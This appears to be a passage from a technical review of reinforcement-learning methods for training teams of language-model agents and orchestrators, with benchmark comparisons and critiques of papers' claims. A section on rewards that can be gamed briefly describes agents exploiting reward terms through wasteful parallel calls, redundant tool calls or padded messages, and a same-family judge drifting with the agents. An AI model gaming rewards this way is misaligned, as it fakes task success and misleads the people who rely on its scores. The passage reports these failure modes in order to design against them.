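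The Sokoban result depends on model size. With Qwen3-1.7B, AT-GRPO reached only 10.0 to 11.5 per cent. Adding agents didn't always help. A seven-agent team of 8B models with a judge scored 47.7 per cent on AIME 2024, less than the two-agent team with separate models. A seven-agent team trained with plain GRPO scored 34.1 per cent.

### One shared model or one per role

Like robots, language-model agents can share one network, with a different prompt for each role, or each can have its own. Sharing saves memory. In the system Zhao and colleagues built, each separate model occupies its own set of graphics processors.

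Separate models did better than a shared one on coding, where writing a program and writing tests are different skills. With Qwen3-1.7B, their average over three coding benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points higher. Zhao and colleagues suggest that roles in maths tasks overlap more and can gain from sharing a model, and the shared 1.7B model did score higher on OlympiadBench, with 39.6 per cent against 35.2. But with the 8B model, separate models scored 7 points higher on AIME 2024 and about 5 points higher on AIME 2025, so the type of task alone doesn't determine which approach works better.

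Models trained together for separate roles can become very specialised. On Plan-Path, a team of two 1.7B models scored 96.0 per cent, and swapping their roles reduced this to 6.0. Agents trained alone and then put in a team reached only 16.0, so most of what the successful pair learned was how to work together.

### Updating one agent at a time

When all the agents update at once, each adapts to colleagues who have already changed. Sequential Agent Tuning updates one agent while the others stay fixed, then moves on to the next. A stage is complete when every agent has had its turn. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SAT*, limit each update by its KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones, and prove that over one stage

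J(new team) − J(old team) ≥ Σ Lᵢ − [2γ/(1 − γ)²] A_max Σ √(δᵢ/2) − Σ ζᵢ/(1 − γ)

J is the team's expected return, and Lᵢ is the estimated gain from agent i's update. The next term penalizes the change in the situations the team meets, where δᵢ is the limit on the KL divergence and A_max is the largest possible advantage. The last term accounts for errors in estimating the advantages. The bound holds for any order of updates.

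For ordinary discount factors, the bound can't guarantee any improvement, although the paper calls it a guarantee of monotonic improvement. Another theorem in the paper limits the gain in return from one update to A_max√(2δ)/(1 − γ), and an accurate Lᵢ obeys the same limit. The penalty is γ/(1 − γ) times that amount, so at γ = 0.9 it is nine times the largest possible gain. For any γ above 0.5, the right-hand side of the bound can't be positive. Smaller steps don't help, because the largest possible gain and the penalty shrink by the same factor. The method may still train well, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

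The main experimental claim is that a team of three Qwen3-4B models beats the much larger Qwen3-32B at mathematics, but the paper reports two conflicting sets of scores for the team. In the abstract and results table, the team is ahead, with 86.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 76.7 on AIME 2025, compared with 81.4 and 72.9 for the large model. In the text, the team's scores are 70.3 and 63.4, which would put it well behind, and the higher scores are attributed to three Llama 8B models. The lower scores are more consistent with the rest of the paper. In the experiments on replacing members, the three 4B models start with an average of 56.5 across both AIME tests and a test of asking useful questions. The lower scores give exactly that average, while the higher ones would give 69.4.

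Replacing two of the three 4B models with Qwen3-8B and continuing to train raised this average from 56.5 to 66.9. Training the same mixed team from scratch gave 66.5, so the main benefit of swapping is that it reuses earlier training. A bigger replacement doesn't always help, since swapping in one Llama 8B model lowered the average to 55.9. A new member has to start out behaving much like the model it replaces. The method achieves this by mixing the two models' probabilities, so the new model's extra ability can show fully only after more training.

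### TeamTR: why old samples cost more in larger teams

Sequential Agent Tuning collects runs at the start of a stage and reuses them to train each agent in turn, weighting them to correct for the updates made since. By the time the last agent is trained, the runs reflect how its teammates behaved before they were updated. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how the resulting error grows.

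Suppose each update shifts the situations that the team meets by at most d, which is proportional to √δ. With uncorrected old runs, the first agent's estimate is off by d because of its own update. The second agent's is off by 2d, because the first agent has changed as well, and agent n's is off by nd. The total is

d(1 + 2 + … + n) = d · n(n + 1)/2

If the team collects new runs after every update, each agent's estimate is off only by its own d, so the total error for n agents is nd. For three agents, the total is 6d with old runs and 3d with new ones. For eight agents, it is 36d with old runs and 8d with new ones.

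TeamTR collects the new runs and limits the size of every update. The sums above are upper limits, but measured errors grew much as they predict, roughly as n^1.94 with old runs and n^1.07 with new ones in teams of up to eight Qwen3-1.7B models. The eight-agent team trained with TeamTR scored 87.9 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 58.7 per cent for sequential training on old runs.

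Three Qwen3-8B models trained with TeamTR reached 88.1 per cent accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 71.1 per cent when they were trained on old runs. Collecting new runs only after every second update gave 79.3 per cent. Removing the limit on the size of updates gave the worst result, 68.3 per cent, so new runs are not enough by themselves.

TeamTR used 158.3 million tokens in that experiment, 11 per cent more than the baseline's 142.5 million. A three-agent team that collected a full batch before every update would need about three times as many runs, so TeamTR presumably used smaller batches.

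The improvement bound has the same penalty as the one for Sequential Agent Tuning and therefore the same weakness. Xie and colleagues describe their measured version of the bound as a diagnostic for training rather than a literal guarantee. The proof also covers only teams in which one agent acts at a time, but those agents can use tools as well as talk. On τ-bench, where agents use tools to serve customers, TeamTR raised the success rate from 45.6 to 52.9 per cent.

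### Credit for each agent and message

TeamTR solves the problem of old samples but still gives every message in a run the same advantage. The simplest way to give agents separate credit is to remove one and measure how the team's reward changes, as difference rewards do. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CCPO, which does this for a pair of agents in which a thinker sends a message to a solver. The thinker's credit is 1 if the solver succeeds only with the message, and 1 − 1 = 0 if it succeeds with or without it.

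A second method from the same paper, SEPO, has the agents evaluate themselves and each other. The task result still has the most weight in the reward, because agents could otherwise earn more by grading generously. Explicit credit assignment often improved results on maths benchmarks, especially MATH-500, but the gains varied with the model and the dataset.

Measuring an agent's contribution by removing it from the team can also mislead. Two checkers that catch the same mistakes would each get zero credit. Shapley values avoid this problem, but calculating them exactly for ten agents would require results from 1,023 different teams.

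C3 gives credit to messages instead of agents. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use an advantage that language-model teams have over robots. Nobody can put a warehouse back exactly as it was a minute ago, but if agents work only from text, a complete record of that text is enough to restart the team at any point. C3 does the following at each message:

1. Restore the record up to that point and have the agent write several alternative messages.
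2. For each alternative, let the rest of the team finish the task one or more times, and average the rewards.
3. Subtract the average for the other alternatives.

If four alternative plans lead to success 75, 50, 50 and 25 per cent of the time, the best plan's credit is its success rate minus the average of the other three, or 0.75 − (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.33. COMA makes the same kind of comparison but estimates the outcomes with a critic, while C3 runs the alternatives.

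C3 never deletes a message, and Chen and colleagues prove that deleting one introduces an error that more runs can't remove. For example, a solver that always works from a plan would face an unfamiliar situation if the plan were left blank. The error is the same for all of an agent's alternatives at a given point, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it distorts comparisons between agents.

To test the credit estimates, the researchers ranked alternative messages in a two-agent team of Qwen3-4B models and compared the rankings with a reference based on 16 continuations per message. C3 with four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. In training a two-agent team, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 percentage points on MATH-500 over five training seeds, and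 used 37 per cent fewer training tokens than MAPPO when messages could have up to 2,048 tokens.

These credits are still noisy. With four alternatives, four continuations each and a reward of 0 or 1, the standard error of one credit can be as high as 0.29, almost as large as the 0.33 in the example. The method is also no longer exact when something outside the record matters, such as a website that changes between runs. Some other methods have a model estimate how the re-run would have gone instead of running it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) recommends treating such estimates as proxies unless researchers have checked them against real re-runs.

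*Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (November 2026) presents OPSD4MAS, a method that assigns credit to individual tokens. It uses a copy of the model as a teacher and gives it facts from messages that the agents exchanged later in the run. For example, if a tester reports that a program fails on an empty list, the teacher recomputes the token probabilities for the coder's draft with that information, and the coder learns to avoid the tokens that became less likely. The method also keeps the reward for the final result. The later messages add information that a single score leaves out, but the method relies on them being correct. *MAS-OPD* (2026) also trains teams by distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's token probabilities, and uses MAGRPO and plain GRPO as baselines.

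### Idle agents

A strong solver can lead the reasoner to stop contributing. If the solver succeeds just as often without a plan, the shared reward does not, on average, favor writing one, and a small length penalty would train the reasoner to write nothing. A weak reasoner whose plans confuse the solver also learns to stop writing them, as the weaker footballer learned not to shoot.

Removal credit stops rewarding the idle reasoner for the solver's success, but it doesn't reward the reasoner for trying if its plans make no difference. AT-GRPO's local rewards do reward such attempts, but they may also reward work the team doesn't need. For example, a tester can earn its local reward with correct but trivial tests.

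It also matters whether the agent is silent or the other agents are ignoring it, and C3's re-runs can reveal the second case. Chen and colleagues measure how much information the next agent's response contains about which alternative message it received. If this is near zero, the next agent is ignoring the message, so rewarding the sender for a better one won't help. Training has to change the next agent instead, or the team can do without the sender.

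### Which earlier ideas carried over

Several ideas from games and robotics work almost unchanged with language models. MAGRPO uses a policy gradient from 2000, and CCPO and C3 build on difference rewards and COMA. HATRPO and HAPPO updated agents one after another in control tasks in 2021, and TeamTR later adapted the idea to text. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) borrows macro-actions, which last several steps, so that agents can choose their next one at different times.

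Central critics and mixing networks such as QMIX's have carried over less well to language-model agents. Liu and colleagues argue that they don't scale to the enormous number of possible prompts and responses, and *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* describes a central critic as computationally demanding and unstable at this size. C3's tests partly support these objections, because the critic ranked messages poorly. Replaying old experience, which MADDPG depended on, is also risky when a few updates change what every agent reads.

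*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) trained teams of agents using a judge's choice of the better of two results. This worked when the agents and the judge were both centralised or both decentralised, but a central judge with decentralised agents did poorly in most domains. A central judge can prefer a joint answer that the agents cannot produce from what each of them knows.

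Without a critic, these methods have to run the team many times. One GRPO group of four answers takes four messages from a single model. For two agents and four turns, MAGRPO and AT-GRPO both need 32 messages. C3 would need about 150 if it tried four alternatives at each of the eight messages, with one continuation each, unless some runs can be used in more than one comparison. With a fixed number of runs, larger teams therefore get fewer alternatives per message. Eight runs per task, divided among five messages, leave fewer than two alternatives for each, and C3 needs at least two.

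Most methods for training language-model agents together do not learn which agents to include. *History Matters* (2026) points out that MAGRPO and CoLLM, a related method, fix in advance which agents take part and how the team combines their outputs. The paper instead trains a policy to decide when an agent should act itself and when it should hand the task to another, with a larger penalty for calling a stronger model.

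## Training a model to assemble and direct a team

A language model called an orchestrator can direct a team of other language models. It splits the task, chooses workers from a pool and decides what each of them sees. Selectors such as BERTeam only pick team members, but an orchestrator also writes their instructions, so it can affect how well they do their jobs.

### Five decisions

Suppose a user wants a table with the founding year, head office and chief executive of twelve companies. Zhang divides the orchestrator's work into five decisions, which look like this in the example:

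1. **When to call up an agent.** The orchestrator can look up all the companies itself or start helpers.
2. **Whom to choose.** A cheap model can probably find a founding year, but a contested merger may need a stronger one.
3. **What each agent sees.** A helper needs a company name and the column headings, but not the other helpers' search results.
4. **How to combine the results.** Two helpers may have used different definitions of "founded".
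5. **When to stop.** If two cells are still empty, another search may not be worth its cost.

Most methods train only the orchestrator and treat the workers as a fixed part of its environment. Zhang describes this as the most common arrangement and the one that takes the fewest resources. However, the workers never get better at following the orchestrator's instructions. Some newer systems, such as WideSeek-R1, train the orchestrator and workers together.

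### The Conductor

The Conductor, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, plans the whole job before any worker starts. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained it from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. After some reasoning, the Conductor outputs three lists of equal length. For each step, the lists give the worker's number, its instruction, and the earlier results it may see. A plan can have up to five steps.

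In one coding problem, a program must count the "complete" subarrays of an array, meaning the unbroken stretches that contain as many distinct values as the whole array. The array 1, 2, 2 has two of them: 1, 2 and 1, 2, 2. The Conductor's plan was:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 2 | 0 |
| Instruction | Develop an efficient algorithm | Write that algorithm in Python |
| Earlier results the worker sees | None | All |

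The workers carry out the steps in order, and the last output is the team's answer. The same format can describe different kinds of teams. If three workers receive none of the others' results and a fourth receives all three, the plan is three independent attempts followed by a judge. If each worker receives the previous worker's result, the plan is a chain.

The reward is 0 if a program can't read the lists, 0.5 if the lists are valid but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the lists are valid and the answer is right. With GRPO, four plans for the same question with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training encourages the correct plan, discourages the unreadable one and does neither for the other two. Once all the plans are readable, a reward of 0.5 has the same effect as a reward of 0, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

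Training the Conductor took only 960 problems and 200 iterations. Its seven workers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, and four smaller open models, with Qwen3-32B counted twice because it was used both with and without extended reasoning. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the short training to the strength of the workers. A small model that has to solve hard problems itself may go a long time without a reward, but the Conductor's workers could solve many of them from the start.

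These are the percentages scored on seven benchmarks, the last three of which were not part of the training mix:

| Benchmark | Conductor | Best worker |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 99.4 | 99.0 (GPT-5) |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 94.1 | 93.5 (GPT-5) |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | 44.75 | 42.20 (GPT-5) |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 83.93 | 82.90 (GPT-5) |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 93.3 | 90.8 (GPT-5) |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | 37.86 | 37.51 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
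| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.5 | 84.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The Conductor averaged 77.27, and GPT-5, the best single worker, averaged 74.78. The Conductor beat the best worker on each benchmark by only about 0.4 to 2.7 points. Using GPT-5 for five of the benchmarks and Gemini for the other two would average 75.8, so a good part of the Conductor's lead over GPT-5 could come from choosing the right model for each kind of question.

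The workers had their maximum reasoning budgets in that comparison. With tighter limits, the Conductor averaged 61.93 on the last three benchmarks, while the best worker averaged 52.34. But the Conductor calls three workers per question on average, so some of this larger gap may come from extra computation.

The instructions also matter. Nielsen and colleagues trained a smaller Conductor with 3 billion parameters, which eventually chose the same workers in the same proportions as the larger one. The larger one still scored higher on LiveCodeBench, which the researchers attribute to its better instructions. During training, the larger Conductor began to add planning and checking steps. It typically used two agents on MMLU questions and three or four on LiveCodeBench problems, although the reward did not penalize extra steps.

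### Kimi K2.5

The Conductor's workers run one at a time, whereas Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can start many helpers during a task and run them at the same time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces the method used to train this ability, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL).

Only the orchestrator learns. The helpers are fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the algorithm treats their outputs as observations. This avoids dividing credit among the agents. To save computation, the developers began training with small helpers and later switched to larger ones.

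The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The first rewards the orchestrator for starting helpers. Without this bonus, the orchestrator tends to do everything itself, a failure that the K2.5 report calls serial collapse. Early in training, the orchestrator probably directs helpers badly, so it earns more by working alone and gets little practice at directing them.

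The bonus creates the opposite problem, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many helpers without dividing the task sensibly. The second term counteracts this by rewarding subtasks that helpers complete. The weights on both terms, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

The developers also limit the number of critical steps in a run:

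CriticalSteps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub)

The sum runs over the stages of the task. S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, usually one, and max S_sub is the number taken by the slowest helper. Suppose it takes five steps to look up one of the twelve companies:

| Arrangement | Critical steps |
|---|---|
| One agent looks up all twelve | 60 |
| Twelve helpers look up one each | 1 + 5 = 6 |
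| One helper looks up ten, two others one each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| Twelve helpers start, but one does all the work | 1 + 60 = 61 |

Starting idle helpers therefore gains nothing. However, critical steps measure waiting time, not total work. Twelve helpers that all look up the same company also take only six critical steps, although eleven of them duplicate the work of the first.

The training tasks included large batches of downloads, long documents and wide searches across many sources. A single agent could hardly finish them within the step limits, but the prompts contained no instruction to use helpers. In wide searches, the trained team was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items found, rose from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent.

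According to Kimi's website, K2.5 can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Zhang reports 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6, but treats these as figures for the deployed system, which may have been trained at a different scale. If GRPO used a 4,000-step task with eight runs per question, each question would take 32,000 steps.

### Testing one part of a plan

A single reward for a whole plan doesn't show which part of it mattered. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, address this by changing one part at a time. Their orchestrator writes a plan that gives each agent a duty, a capacity level, which determines the worker model, and dependencies, meaning the other agents whose output it receives. During training, the algorithm runs the plan and then a copy with one of three edits:

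- It replaces an agent's specific duty with a generic one.
- It moves an agent down one capacity level.
- It deletes one dependency.

The difference in reward is

ΔR = R(original plan) − R(edited plan)

Training makes the original choice more likely than the edited one if ΔR is positive, and less likely if ΔR is negative. Only the words that express that choice receive this extra signal, while ordinary GRPO still compares whole plans.

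The reward is a score for task success plus a bonus for using few tokens, minus penalties for the number of agents, the number of links between them and the depth of the plan. Suppose a plan has the largest model check some arithmetic and earns 1.10. Replacing it with a smaller model still gives the right answer and raises the reward to 1.25. Then ΔR is 1.10 − 1.25 = −0.15, and the orchestrator learns to assign the smaller model to such checks. A wrong answer earns a smaller token bonus, so a failure earns less than a success that uses the same number of tokens.

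These edits provide the comparison from a shared starting point that Zhang considers necessary for judging an orchestrator's decisions. But all three simplify the plan, and none adds or removes an agent, so the orchestrator can only learn whether the team needed another member by comparing whole plans.

COLLATOR averaged 90.72 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 88.53 for the best fixed team and 86.76 for a single model whose final answer was chosen by a vote among several attempts. On the three benchmarks where Chen and colleagues tested the edits separately, adding them to GRPO raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points and cut token use by 10 to 32 per cent, so the edits helped mainly by saving computation. The benchmarks are fairly easy, and nearly every method scored above 96 per cent on one set of school arithmetic problems.

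### Making cost part of the reward

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that plans in stages. The orchestrator sets a milestone, such as finding each company's official website, and divides it into subtasks for the workers. Independent subtasks run in parallel. When the results are in, the orchestrator sets the next milestone or ends the run.

To judge a decision, the training algorithm returns to the point where it was made, tries another milestone or plan, and reruns the rest of the task, much as C3 does with messages. Each decision receives three rewards.

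The completeness reward is 1 if the plan is valid and runs, and 0 otherwise. The cost reward scales token counts the way GRPO scales rewards but reverses the sign, so three alternatives that use 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens receive about +1.2, 0 and −1.2.

The performance reward for a decision depends on how many of the runs that follow it succeed. It estimates the probability that the decision has a higher success rate than one that failed every time in the same number of runs. With four runs, the rewards for zero to four successes are 0.50, 0.78, 0.92, 0.98 and 1.00. The first success raises the reward most, and a decision that succeeds in two of the four runs gets almost as high a reward as one that succeeds in all four. Even so, replacing this reward with the plain average of the results lowered task scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

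The cost reward doesn't depend on whether the run succeeded, so a quick failure scores well on it, and the performance reward has to outweigh it. In practice, the combination worked. The table gives the average task score in per cent, followed by the tokens per task in thousands, weighted by each worker's cost:

| Training | Maths | Simulated household and shopping tasks | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
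| All three rewards | 52.3 / 6.2 | 66.5 / 3.3 | 14.2 / 10.4 |
| No cost reward | 50.6 / 11.3 | 65.1 / 5.7 | 13.5 / 12.9 |
| Separate complete runs instead of branches | 48.8 / 7.8 | 62.3 / 4.4 | 10.0 / 11.8 |

In these experiments, removing the cost reward raised token use by 24 to 82 per cent, but the scores fell slightly.

E3-Orch also learned to match workers to tasks. During training, the share of calls it sent to the cheaper of its two workers rose from 59 to 75 per cent on MATH500, but fell from 55 to 32 per cent in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the stronger worker was more useful.

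### Learning when to stop

None of the 84 works in Zhang's survey, which runs to 4 May 2026, explicitly trained the decision to stop. Runs ended when they reached a fixed limit or when an outside check confirmed the answer. Zhang suggests adding a stop action and training it on a reward that includes a penalty for continuing. For example, if another round would raise the chance of a correct answer from 80 to 84 per cent but carry a penalty equivalent to 5 percentage points, the orchestrator should stop.

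ParaManager, one of the systems in the survey, already comes close to this. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) give a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator an action that ends the run and a reward that falls once token use or tool costs exceed a target. But the training doesn't directly compare stopping now with continuing for another round.

E3-Orch can end the run after any milestone, but only its milestones and plans receive direct credit, so it learns when to stop indirectly. Its branching method could provide a direct comparison between stopping and continuing, which training currently lacks, if one branch stopped and another went on from the same point.

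One version of the Conductor sees the result of its first plan, then either returns that result or writes another plan. On BigCodeBench, this raised the score from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent with less than twice as many calls. GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly on these problems, and the Conductor gave more of the work to Claude and Gemini in its second plans.

### Always calling the same model

An orchestrator with a pool of workers may still use only one. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) calls this routing collapse and reports an extreme case in Router-R1, an orchestrator trained with PPO. Across nine benchmarks, Router-R1 sent 98.02 per cent of its calls to LLaMA-3.1-70B and less than 1 per cent to each of the other models.

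Ordinary reinforcement learning can easily produce this concentration. If one model succeeds more often early in training, the orchestrator calls it more and the others less, so it collects little evidence about where a cheaper model would do just as well. But if only accuracy matters and one worker is best at everything, the orchestrator should always call that worker. The Conductor also settled on its three strongest workers and seldom used the rest.

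In Router-R1's case, better choices were available. *SkillOrchestra* proposes a system of the same name that does not train the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. It tries different workers on the same questions and compares successful runs with failed ones. A language model then describes the skill that made the difference, such as symbolic logic, and the system records how often each worker succeeds at tasks that need it. For each new step, it picks the worker with the highest value of

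estimated success rate − λ × expected cost

Suppose a large model succeeds 85 per cent of the time at a cost of 6 cents, and a small one succeeds 80 per cent of the time at a cost of 1 cent. If each cent counts as much as 2 percentage points of success, the large model's value is 85 − 12 = 73 and the small model's is 80 − 2 = 78, so the task goes to the small model.

On seven sets of factual questions, SkillOrchestra averaged 47.4 per cent at a cost of 38.4 cents, while Router-R1 averaged 41.6 per cent at 51.8 cents. SkillOrchestra sent 45 per cent of its calls to its most-used worker. In a test with search and programming tools, it scored 84.3 per cent for $72.70, while ToolOrchestra, trained with GRPO, scored 76.3 per cent for $92.70. Learning was also about 700 times cheaper for SkillOrchestra than for Router-R1, and 300 times cheaper than for ToolOrchestra. Reinforcement learning is therefore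 not always the best way to learn which worker to choose, at least when the skills a task needs are easy to identify.

### Needless splitting and rewards that can be gamed

A bonus for parallel work can make an orchestrator split tasks that a single agent should do. ParaManager's reward could have this effect. It is the sum of four scores, each worth at most 1, for a correct answer, the right format, diversity and efficiency. The diversity score gives half a point if the average number of parallel calls reaches a threshold and half a point if the orchestrator uses enough different tools.

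| Run | Correct | Format | Diversity | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer from a few similar calls | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong answer from varied parallel calls, within the cost target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

GRPO would give both runs the same advantage. Yuan and colleagues report good results, so ParaManager evidently didn't learn to ignore the answer, but the formula still allows wasteful calls. K2.5's fading weights are safer because the bonus for parallel work eventually disappears, but Zhang notes that the exact schedule is not public and that nobody has a general rule for when to end such a bonus.

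Zhang lists other ways agents can exploit rewards. A bonus for successful tool calls can lead to redundant calls, though basing tool rewards on the final result reduces this problem. A score for messages can lead to longer ones. If the judge is a language model from the same family as the agents, the two can drift together until the judge's scores are no longer informative. One remedy is a check that doesn't depend on another model's opinion, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

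### Orchestrators without special training

A general-purpose model can also direct a team if a prompt explains how. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way on 400 problems from eight kinds of task, including downloading files, finding the cause of a computer failure and writing long surveys. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or answer questions itself, so it had to rely on helpers, which all ten models chose from the same pool.

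GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.49, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.51. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the lowest, 25.15, and often cost more to run than a larger model from the same family. Even GPT-5.4 scored only about 10 per cent on diagnosing computer failures and on a treasure hunt in which helpers had to explore an unknown map.

Another language model rated how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining was rated lowest overall, especially on long texts and wide searches. The training methods above mostly give separate credit for the plan and the choice of workers, not for combining, although the Conductor's training covers this step because its last worker's answer determines the reward.

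More parallel work didn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5, the only model tested on SwarmBench known to have been trained to direct a team, ran the most helpers at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. K2.5 came ninth overall with a score of 32.81, and second to last on wide search, the kind of task on which its developers had reported large gains. Its low score may be partly because SwarmBench doesn't let the orchestrator use tools directly, as K2.5's could in training.

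Gao and colleagues also improved the orchestrators without changing their weights. Their method, SwarmExp, extracts lessons from earlier runs, including what each worker is good at, and adds them to the orchestrator's prompt. Performance rose on several of the benchmark's tasks.

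## Whether a team does better than one agent at the same cost

The Conductor beat GPT-5 by a small margin, but it averaged three calls per question, compared with one for GPT-5. Some of AT-GRPO's largest gains came from teams with an extra agent that wrote search programs. Neither comparison separates the effect of teamwork from the effect of more computation or better tools.

### Three baselines

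Suppose three models working alone solve 5, 4 and 4 of ten problems, covering 7 different problems in total. A team of the three that solves 6 beats its strongest member. But a routing oracle, an imagined selector that always picks the right model for each problem, would solve 7 without any discussion, so the team may have solved only problems that its members could already solve. A team that solves 8 must have solved at least one problem that no member solved alone.

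The oracle is a harder baseline than the strongest member, but it doesn't control for compute. It usually chooses from one answer per member, while a team that talks for several rounds gets many more attempts. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so extra attempts alone can produce solutions that the first ones missed. A compute-matched comparison therefore lets one agent use as much compute as the whole team, either to reason for longer or to generate several answers and vote on them.

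### One agent with the team's thinking budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should in principle win such a comparison. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that team members pass on. The members write M from C, so by the data processing inequality

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

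where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent with C could write the same messages to itself and answer from those. Its lowest achievable error rate therefore can't be higher than that of an agent with only M.

The argument assumes that one agent can read everything the team can and use it perfectly, but real models miss information in long or noisy contexts. It also leaves out the computation needed to get from C to an answer.

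Tran and Kiela gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Answering the questions required combining several facts. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of the single agent and three of the teams over four models and two question sets. In the sequential team, each agent does one step and passes its result to the next.

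| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 |

Tran and Kiela disregard the teams' lead at 100 tokens, because no system can reason usefully with so few. The single agent had the highest average at every larger budget, but its lead over the best team shrank from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set, debate beat the ordinary single agent at every budget from 500 tokens up. The results therefore support using one agent by default, although a team does better in some settings.

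Each approach also got some questions right that the other got wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 of 1,175 questions, only the sequential team on 72, and both on 265. The single agent therefore scored 33 per cent and the team 29, but always picking the correct answer when either had it would have scored 39. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things per question, which helped when the single agent had searched too narrowly and hurt when the team drifted away from the question.

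When the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the context with random words, the sequential team did better than the single agent, as the theory allows. Neither deleting words nor adding irrelevant sentences gave the team a clear lead.

Hand-written prompts might put a team at a disadvantage. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) therefore used evolutionary search to improve the prompts of both the team and the single agent, with the same number of model calls for each. One fixed model with 7 billion parameters played every role. The team had a planner, an executor, and a critic that stepped in when the executor got stuck.

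On 134 household tasks, the evolved single agent's success rate was 9.7 percentage points higher than an unevolved single agent's, and the evolved team's was 11.2 points higher. The team solved nine tasks that the evolved single agent failed, and the single agent solved seven that the team failed, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.80). The team also used 32.2 calls per task in the test, compared with 18.0 for the single agent. The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and the critic, working from its default instructions, never changed the executor's decision. With so few tasks, the true difference could be several points in either direction, and the result may not hold for teams of different models.

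### Teams that dilute their experts

Different models know different things, so a mixed team has more to gain from talking. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models discuss each problem for four rounds and then vote. They report that the teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of their best member on five benchmarks. However, the "best member" in that calculation changes from problem to problem, which makes it the routing oracle. These are the scores in per cent:

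| Benchmark | Team | Team told who the expert is | Strongest member | Routing oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The 41.1 per cent figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where (47.5 − 28.0)/47.5 = 0.411. The team was only 1 point behind its strongest single model there, and the gap was large only on MATH-500. Teams that were told which member was the expert on each problem beat their strongest member on four of the five benchmarks, but identifying the expert requires the answer key, which a team in use wouldn't have.

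The clearer evidence that teams waste expertise comes from ranking tasks. In one, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht, and one member is given the official reasons for the correct ranking. The team's error was 56 per cent higher than this expert's, and 59 per cent higher when every member was told who the expert was. In a similar task set on the moon, teams whose members proposed more compromises did worse relative to their expert. The gap also grew as teams went from two to eight agents. Compromise did limit the damage when one member tried to sabotage the ranking. These tasks used two small, older models with no training in teamwork, so better organisation or training might still help.

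### What joint training adds

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, tested reinforcement learning in three kinds of team:

- In Eval-Opt, a generator answers and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back, for up to three attempts on maths problems.
- In Voting, three generators answer separately and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
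- In Orch-Workers, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each write a solution, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

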